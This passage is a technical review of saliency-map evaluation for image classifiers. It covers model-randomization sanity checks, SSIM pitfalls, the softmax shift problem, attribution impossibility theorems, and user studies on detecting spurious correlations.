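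A toy model shows how the task matters. Suppose a network computes a × (brightness of the strokes in the top half) + b × (brightness of the strokes in the bottom half). A random network might have a = 0.7 and b = −1.2, and a digit classifier might learn a = 2 and b = 3. The absolute value of gradient × input highlights the whole digit for both networks. A network trained only to detect whether the bottom half is missing can learn a = 0, and the same method then highlights only the bottom half.

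Yona and Greenfeld put this in terms of cause and effect. The task determines both what network training produces and which images the test uses, and the map depends on the network and the image. Besides the direct effect of the model on the map, there is therefore an indirect connection: model ← task → image → map. In causal inference this is a back-door path, an association that is not an effect of the model. To remove it, they compare the maps separately for each task t and average the differences:

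Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

Here S(x; M_t) is the map of image x from a network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of task t given the image. The original test is the special case with one natural task.

The formal argument seems weaker than the point it supports, because the original test compares two maps of the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks a path through it. But the formula makes clear that the effect of training depends on the task, so a failure on one task may not carry over to another.

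To show this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight:

- They deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell damaged images from whole ones. For whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99 percent accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object that it had to classify.
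- They paired small ImageNet pictures, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboon. The label was the class of the picture from the first group. A ResNet-18 reached about 77 percent accuracy, and its maps highlighted only the relevant picture, while the maps of a random ResNet-18 covered both.

The vanilla gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed the test on all these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either one, and that it may be too weak a requirement to distinguish between methods at all.

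Their evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. The task can't be the only reason Guided Backpropagation originally failed, because the vanilla gradient changed on the same photographs and the same network. The task also seems a poor explanation for the nearly identical maps of the X-ray, because two networks that both respond to bones would not have to agree in that much detail.

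The result can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They inspected the maps from the fully randomized networks and scored them on six features, such as whether they looked like an edge detector's output. The maximum score is 7, and a higher score means the maps are more sensitive to the weights.

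| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | The same with SmoothGrad | IG | The same with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The scores vary more between detectors than between methods, and SmoothGrad changes none of them. One reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and returns the vanilla gradient. The scores are subjective and cover only 15 images. What counts as a pass is also unclear, because Padmanabhan and colleagues say in the text that every method passes but say in two captions that Faster R-CNN fails.

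### Why pure noise gets the best score

Many of the comparisons use SSIM. For two patches at the same place in maps A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, and σ_AB is the covariance, which is positive when the two patches tend to rise and fall together. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The index for the whole map is the average over all patches.

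Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that if the covariance can't be negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. The second factor is the only one that contains the covariance, and its smallest value is C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). The first factor never exceeds 1, so the minimum SSIM is no higher than this. Two maps of independent random numbers have an expected covariance of zero, so a method that returns fresh noise each time, whatever the image and network, gets the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared error between normalized maps.

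Noise can also help a method pass when its maps are only partly noise. Suppose each map is the sum of a fixed pattern with variance s², which doesn't depend on the weights, and independent noise with variance n². If the maps have equal means and SSIM's constants are negligible, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomization is s² / (s² + n²). This is 1 without noise and 0.1 if n² = 9s², although the pattern survives completely in both cases. Averaging each map over 50 copies with independent noise would divide n² by 50 and raise the SSIM from 0.1 to 0.85. An averaging method can therefore do much worse on this test than its base method just because its maps are less noisy.

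The vanilla gradient's pass may be less impressive than it seems. Work on shattered gradients found that gradients in deep ReLU networks can resemble noise. The normalized mean squared error between unrelated maps with a mean of zero is 2. Binder and colleagues measured values close to 2 between maps from before and after randomization, for both the vanilla gradient and IG, and they suspect that gradient noise is responsible. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, adding noise to the photographs was enough to make gradient maps almost unrelated, without any change to the network.

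The vanilla gradient still passes. It gives the same map every time for the same image and network, so any change after randomization must come from the weights. Noise makes it hard to compare how much different methods' maps change, but noise alone can't make the gradient pass.

SSIM can also be too high. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If a few very bright pixels set the scale of a map, most patches will have little variance. Two unrelated patches with the same mean and variances of 0.0002 will score 0.0009/0.0013, or 0.69. This may be why *Debugging Tests* found an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of zero between vanilla gradient maps from networks trained on clothing and on digits. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing each map by its root mean square instead of its maximum, which depends on a single pixel and varies a lot.

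A shared artefact has a similar effect. With Guided Backpropagation, the randomized Faster R-CNN's maps have a checkerboard pattern. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the pattern kept the SSIM between these maps and the trained network's maps high, even though its centre moved across the image.

### What stays the same when the top layers are random

Until the last step of the cascading test, some of the lower layers still have their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write a partly randomized network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the randomized layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever the weights in g are. A faithful map must give that pixel a score of about zero both before and after the randomization, so the two maps will be partly alike.

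They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the trained weights up to layer 12 and randomizing the rest with five different seeds. The LRP maps still showed the outline of a fish and a golf ball next to its hole, and still marked a lake and the grass as unimportant. Mapping the activations of φ alone gave a related pattern. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar observation about SmoothGrad, whose maps come to resemble a noisy edge image, not complete noise, during the cascade.

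Few pixels in a photograph have no effect at all on the lower layers, so Binder and colleagues add an argument about strong and weak activations. A random layer multiplies each activation by a random weight. Suppose every activation in a large-valued group is at least K times as large as any in a small-valued group. If the large-valued group makes a positive contribution to a neuron, the probability that the small-valued group contributes more is at most

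½ − arctan(K / γ) / π, where γ = √(number of small activations / number of large ones)

For K = 10, this is about 3 percent when the groups are equal in size, 9 percent when there are nine times as many small activations as large ones, and 25 percent when there are 100 times as many. Regions with strong activations will therefore usually still dominate the output. The outline of a bright object remains visible in an IG map for the same reason.

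This applies to methods that score an activation by its contribution, such as gradient × input, Shapley values and LRP. For the vanilla gradient, the score of an activation that feeds a neuron depends on the weight but not on the activation's size, so the gradient's map can change more than the other methods' maps without being more faithful.

Skip connections preserve even more. In a ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top and compared the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after for three images. The scores remained strongly correlated, and the LRP maps barely changed. The part of each map that went through the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the part that went through the random layer changed a lot but was weaker.

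They approximate such a network as A(x, θ) + B(x), where only A contains the random weights θ. For any method that satisfies linearity, the network's map is then the map of A plus the map of B, and the map of B stays the same when θ changes. To score better on the test, a method would have to leave out part of B or add noise, and either would make the map less accurate.

This convincingly defends methods whose maps stay the same when a single layer is randomized, because the network still behaves much as it did. It is less convincing for the full cascade, which begins with the layer that produces the class scores. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.1 percent, or chance level, as soon as they randomized one layer, starting from either the top or the bottom. The network may still use familiar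 features after that, but its predictions are meaningless. Once every layer is random, trained lower layers can no longer explain why a map looks the same.

### A test that ranks the methods the other way round

Binder and colleagues began their investigation because two kinds of test ranked saliency methods differently. Using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one at a time, with the same patches from a blurred copy and measured how fast the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the vanilla gradient, gradient × input and IG. In the top-down randomization test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than those three methods.

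The occlusion test at least uses the trained network that the map is supposed to explain. But blurring an object's outline probably harms any classifier, so a method that traces outlines might do well without reflecting this network. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have shown how large this effect is. Guided Backpropagation also fared worse under ROAR, where it did worse than random removal on ImageNet. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that the results depend on what replaces the occluded regions.

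The disagreement weakens the case for ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomization, but it can't establish that Guided Backpropagation is the better method. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, not to compare two methods that both pass. They also suggest leaving out pixels that the lower layers ignore and the part of the map that passes through skip connections, though this would mean adapting the test to each architecture.

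### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues proposed two new versions of the weight test. The smooth version deals with noise by averaging each method's maps over noisy copies of the image, once for the trained network and once for the randomized one, and comparing the averages. In effect, it applies the original test to the SmoothGrad version of every method. They recommend 50 copies, since the results changed little beyond that. They also randomize the layers from the bottom up so that trained lower layers don't preserve old features.

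As we would expect from the noise theorem, averaging over 50 copies strongly raised the SSIM of the gradient-based methods but hardly changed that of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP. The largest gap between methods shrank by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the gap must therefore have causes other than noise, unless much of the noise remains after averaging.

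The smooth test takes about 50 times as much computation and is less informative for SmoothGrad, whose maps are already averages. Hedström and colleagues also concede that noise is arguably a property of a method. If people will see the noisy map, testing a cleaner one may be misleading.

The efficient version avoids similarity measures altogether. It computes one map from the trained network and one from a fully random network, and it measures the complexity ξ of each. To compute ξ, it sorts the pixel scores into 100 bins and takes the entropy of the proportions p_i:

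ξ = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The test result is the relative increase in entropy, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained. Suppose 90 percent of the trained network's scores fall into one bin and 10 percent into another, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the random network's scores are spread evenly over four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and the increase is about 3.3. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to show an increase, because a random network's output contains less information.

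With this change, a method that returns random numbers no longer poses a problem, since its maps are equally complex for both networks and its result is near zero. But the change creates another problem, because the histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If the highlights moved from a dog to the grass beside it and the values stayed the same, the result would also be zero, even though the map had changed.

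The two tests also rank methods very differently. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and a random control on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad in the efficient test, contrary to the original finding. The random control did worse than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by a small margin. No method was consistently best.

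They measured each test's reliability. A reliable test should give similar scores and rankings when the images or weights change slightly, and different ones when the changes are disruptive. The table shows each test's reliability score, averaged over four groups of saliency methods. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset and network | Original test | Smooth test | Efficient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
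| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The original test was never the best in the 16 individual comparisons, but most of the improvements over it were small, and the only large one was for the efficient test on MNIST. A reliable test can also be invalid, because it can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing.

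The test's results also depend on the order in which layers are randomized. When Hedström and colleagues ran the original test from the bottom up instead of the top down, every method's maps changed more, including those of Guided Backpropagation. The differences between methods shrank, but their ranking changed only slightly. Both orders end with a completely random network, so the order can only affect the steps in between.

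### Transformers

Researchers still use the original test on newer architectures. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) applied the top-down version to their Hindered Transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and normally mixes information between them at every layer. The Hindered Transformer keeps the patches separate, so each class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches. These contributions form the saliency map, which satisfies completeness by construction and requires no gradients.

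This architecture shows why a map that changes little isn't necessarily wrong. The final layer multiplies each patch's vector by a vector of class weights. Randomizing only those weights leaves the patch vectors unchanged. If one patch's vector is ten times as long as another's and points in an unrelated direction, it will still have the larger absolute score about 94 percent of the time. Much of the outline could therefore survive, even though the map correctly divides both the old score and the new one among the patches.

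Randomizing all the weights avoids this problem, but the tester still has to choose a similarity measure, and that choice determined the result for the medical transformer in *qZACH-ViT*.

### Which verdicts survive

Passing is necessary for some uses, but it is weak evidence that a map is correct. Rearranging the pixels of every vanilla gradient map in the same random order doesn't change the rank correlation between any two maps. By that measure, the scrambled method passes whenever the vanilla gradient does, even though its highlights are in the wrong places. The vanilla gradient, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did respond to the weights in the original experiments, and none of the objections overturns that result. They do undermine the idea that a method whose maps change more is more faithful.

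Guided Backpropagation's maps followed the relevant object in Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, and the maps from all the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed at least somewhat under randomization, so the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model is too strong. But on some networks and images, people can't tell from a Guided Backpropagation map whether the network is trained, so the map doesn't help them check what that network has learned. This is true even if the task is the reason the maps look alike. If a trained and a random network depend on the same pixels, even a perfect map of those pixels can't tell them apart.

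How much a failure matters depends on how the map is used. Debugging a network or studying what it has learned requires a map that changes with the weights, but a good outline could be enough for someone who only wants to draw a box around an object. The results vary so much between networks that Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend repeating the test for every combination of model and method.

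## Failures that averaging cannot remove

Averaging over more noisy copies, baselines or training runs can make a map precise and stable. It doesn't help when the map explains the wrong quantity, or when it explains the right quantity but doesn't answer the user's question.

### A shift that every class score shares

Most saliency methods explain a class score, S_c, but the softmax depends only on the differences between these scores. Adding the same function g(x) to every score therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

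exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Adding the same function g of the input to every class score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the factor exp(g) appears in every term and cancels. But it changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that g can be any function, so two networks that always make the same predictions can have completely different maps.

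Suppose a two-class network outputs the scores x₁ and 0. The probability of the first class depends only on x₁, and the gradient of the first score is (1, 0). Adding 10x₂ to both scores gives x₁ + 10x₂ and 10x₂. Every prediction stays the same, but the gradient of the first score is now (1, 10). The saliency map therefore ranks x₂ above x₁, although x₂ can't affect the prediction.

IG and SmoothGrad have the same problem. At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the IG scores change from (1, 0) to (1, 10). The new scores sum to 11, which is the change in the first class score from the baseline to the input, so completeness holds. SmoothGrad gives (1, 10) at any noise level, because every noisy copy has the same gradient. For a general g, the IG map changes by the IG map of g, and the SmoothGrad map changes by the gradient of a blurred g.

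A deletion test can even confirm the misleading map. Setting x₂ to 0 at (1, 1) lowers the first class's score from 11 to 1, while its probability stays at 0.73. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of in the class score.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the shift in an image classifier with Grad-CAM. After the shift, the maps of the class scores highlight the upper left corner of the picture, while the maps of the probabilities do not change.

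The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine g, even when nobody adds such a function on purpose. To explain why the gradients of ordinary networks nevertheless show recognisable objects, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest treating exp(S_c(x)) as an unnormalised probability density that is higher for more typical images of class c. The gradient of S_c then points towards more typical images of the class. If this is right, a map may show what images of the class look like rather than what the network uses to tell the classes apart.

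To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training. The second and third had an extra term in the training loss, which moved the implied density closer to the real images in one and further away in the other. The fourth had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked least important and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks with the closer density and the gradient penalty did best, and the network with the more distant density did worst.

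They also used maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in images for the ordinary network. The maps from the two best networks preserved its accuracy better than its own maps did. This fits the hypothesis, because knowing what typical images look like could help find pixels that any classifier can do without. It also means a map can do well on a removal test even if it comes from a different network than the one being tested.

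Srinivas and Fleuret recommend either not explaining class scores with gradients or using networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties, the density term or the gradient penalty. Accuracy fell from 78.0 percent to 72.2 percent with the density term and to 76.6 percent with the gradient penalty.

A simpler remedy is to explain a different output. In the example, the difference between the two class scores is x₁ both before and after the shift, so its gradient and its IG scores are both (1, 0). With more classes, one can take the score of the class being explained and subtract either the highest score among the other classes or the mean of all the scores. The shift also leaves the probability unchanged, but the gradient of the probability nearly vanishes when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class.

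A pixel may appear in the map of a difference, such as "gazelle minus impala", only because it counts against "impala". Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities because of this same drawback. The drawback seems acceptable if the question is why the network chose one class over the other, since that choice depends only on the comparison.

### From a score to the model's behaviour

Users often take a positive score to mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature has no effect. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that scores from IG and SHAP can't support such inferences without further assumptions about the model. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

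An example with one feature shows how most of the proof works. Suppose the input is 3, the baseline is 0, and the question is whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases from 2.5 to 3.5. Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at f(3) − f(0). Each of the three models below is linear between neighboring points in the table.

| Model | f(0) | f(2.5) | f(3) | f(3.5) | Score |
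|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rises near 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B, falls near 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C, rises near 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

A and B have the same score even though they behave in opposite ways. C behaves identically to A near the input, but its score differs from A's and is zero, although C's output clearly responds to the feature.

Any rule that uses only the score must answer "falling" with some probability h when the score is 1. It is then right about A with probability 1 − h and about B with probability h. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if a coin toss chose the answer. The theorem generalises this to any two behaviours near the input. For every complete and linear method, the worst-case probabilities of recognising the two behaviours add up to at most 1.

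The example can also be one part of a model with many features. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, linearity makes each feature's score depend only on its own function. Averaging over baselines doesn't help either. The score is then f(3) minus the mean output at the baselines, and changing the function away from 3 can give this mean any value. The theorem therefore covers Expected Gradients as well as IG with a single baseline. Applying SmoothGrad to IG also fails to separate A from B, because adding symmetric noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to the input leaves the mean output at 1 for both.

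The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and at least some of the baselines lie outside the range the question is about. Second, the possible models include functions that have either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and their scores do reveal the behaviour.

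The theorem doesn't cover the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the vanilla gradient always shows whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, it can fail too.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't make a method's scores informative about the model's behaviour near the input. IG and SHAP have both properties, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to describe the theorem as proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at the same time.

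The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a result about averages. They consider the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and claim that at x = 1 the IG score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models. With n = 2 and baselines of 0.8 and −0.8 in equal numbers, the signs disagree for 31 percent of the models. But the proof requires the baselines to have a mean of zero, a condition missing from the statement. If all the baselines are 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2 percent of the models. Even in this simple family, how often the signs disagree depends heavily on the baselines.

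Their experiments are more persuasive for tabular data than for images. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested how well the scores predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to that feature. They determined the correct answers by moving the feature by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recording the output. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result has less bearing on how people read heatmaps, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually look for highlighted regions.

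Someone who has the narrower question of what happens between 2.5 and 3.5 can test it directly by running the model at 2.9 and 3.1. Model A's output rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and model B's falls from 1.1 to 0.9, so two evaluations of each model show the direction of change, which no IG score could.

Checking whether the output changes anywhere within a range takes more evaluations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a possible watermark of ten pixels. If the model's steepness has a known limit, about 20,000 evaluations will detect an effect of more than 1 percent from a 5 percent change in those pixels, with a success rate above 90 percent and no false alarms. Searching over all the pixels of a photograph would take too many evaluations, so a saliency map may still be useful for choosing which pixels to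 test.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if two features are always equal in the training data, one of two equally accurate networks may learn to use only the first feature and the other only the second. A ranking that puts the same feature first for both networks is wrong about one of them. Averaging the two networks' maps gives the features equal scores, which is stable but describes neither network. Like other averages over training runs, this average is suitable only for questions about the data.

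### What people detect with the maps

A saliency map that measures the right thing must still help the person who looks at it. Chaszczewicz (2023) argues in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that even an ideal metric would not be enough if people judge maps by eye, because the conclusions they draw from them would also have to be useful for the task.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* tested saliency maps on classifiers that relied on the background. In the training images for one classifier, every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, and the network reached 97 percent accuracy on backgrounds alone. The paper used SSIM to compare this network's maps with an ideal map that marks only the background. The vanilla gradient scored 0.62, SmoothGrad 0.63 and IG 0.70, so the maps did attribute importance to the background, but SmoothGrad barely improved on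 the vanilla gradient.

VarGrad scored only 0.08 on this comparison, but weighting the ideal map by VarGrad's own map of the background alone raised the score to 0.98. VarGrad may concentrate its values in too few pixels to match an ideal map that marks the background evenly, so the low score does not necessarily mean that it missed the background.

In the user study of dog-breed classifiers, 54 people rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With the vanilla gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With IG, it was 3 for both. For all three methods, most participants noticed that the flawed classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier.

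Participants more firmly rejected a classifier trained on partly wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong. The medians were 1 for the gradient and IG and 2 for SmoothGrad. *Debugging Tests* acknowledges that people who can recognise dog breeds may rely on the predictions more than people would in an unfamiliar task.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what flaw to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes changed more than 85 percent of the predictions to the class that had the signal in training, and as normal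 if it changed less than 10 percent.

The table gives the SSIM between the maps for tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method should score high for the network that relies on the tag and much lower for the normal network.

| Task and method | Relies on the tag | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, vanilla gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Hands, IG | 0.67 | 0.46 |
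| Knees, vanilla gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Knees, IG | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs, vanilla gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, IG | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The differences are small, and for the vanilla gradient on dogs, the normal network's maps resemble the ideal map more. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. SmoothGrad widens the gap for hands but almost eliminates it for knees. Part of every score may come from dark areas that the maps share with the ideal map, so the comparison between the two networks is more informative than the absolute scores. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods revealed it well even when the researchers knew to look for it.

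Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two networks' maps of images without the tag, the only images that someone unaware of the tag might inspect. The SSIM was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the three methods. They conclude that the maps give no reliable warning of an unknown signal. The SSIM values alone don't establish this, because the researchers' own scale classes a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, so the maps did differ. But two normal networks from different training runs can also have very different maps, and a user normally has only one network to inspect.

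Their user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, and a second saw only the predictions. A third saw the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes. A fourth saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median recommendations on the same five-point scale.

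| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the median rating for flawed networks from 4 only to 3, the middle of the scale, and the warning didn't lower it further. Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV results tended to reject the flawed networks. Participants didn't see vanilla gradient or IG maps.

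Better scores on automatic tests don't guarantee better decisions. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports that SmoothGrad-Squared applied to IG beat plain IG in its faithfulness tests on a network with a known spurious correlation. It infers that this method is the most promising for helping users find the problem. The user studies above give reason to doubt that inference, and so does Bhusal and colleagues' finding that students placed more trust in less accurate networks with cleaner maps. That finding suggests that cleaner maps can make people more confident without improving their judgment.

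A suspected spurious signal can be tested more directly than with a saliency map, by adding it to images of other classes and counting how often the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this check to classify their networks. It works for a blurred background as well as for a tag, and a saliency map can help by suggesting which signals to try. They recommend using the maps only to confirm a suspected, visible signal, on images that contain it and for the class it goes with, but even this seems to trust the maps too much, given the false alarms in the first table. If nobody suspects a signal, testing the network on images from another hospital may expose the fault without anyone having to guess its cause.
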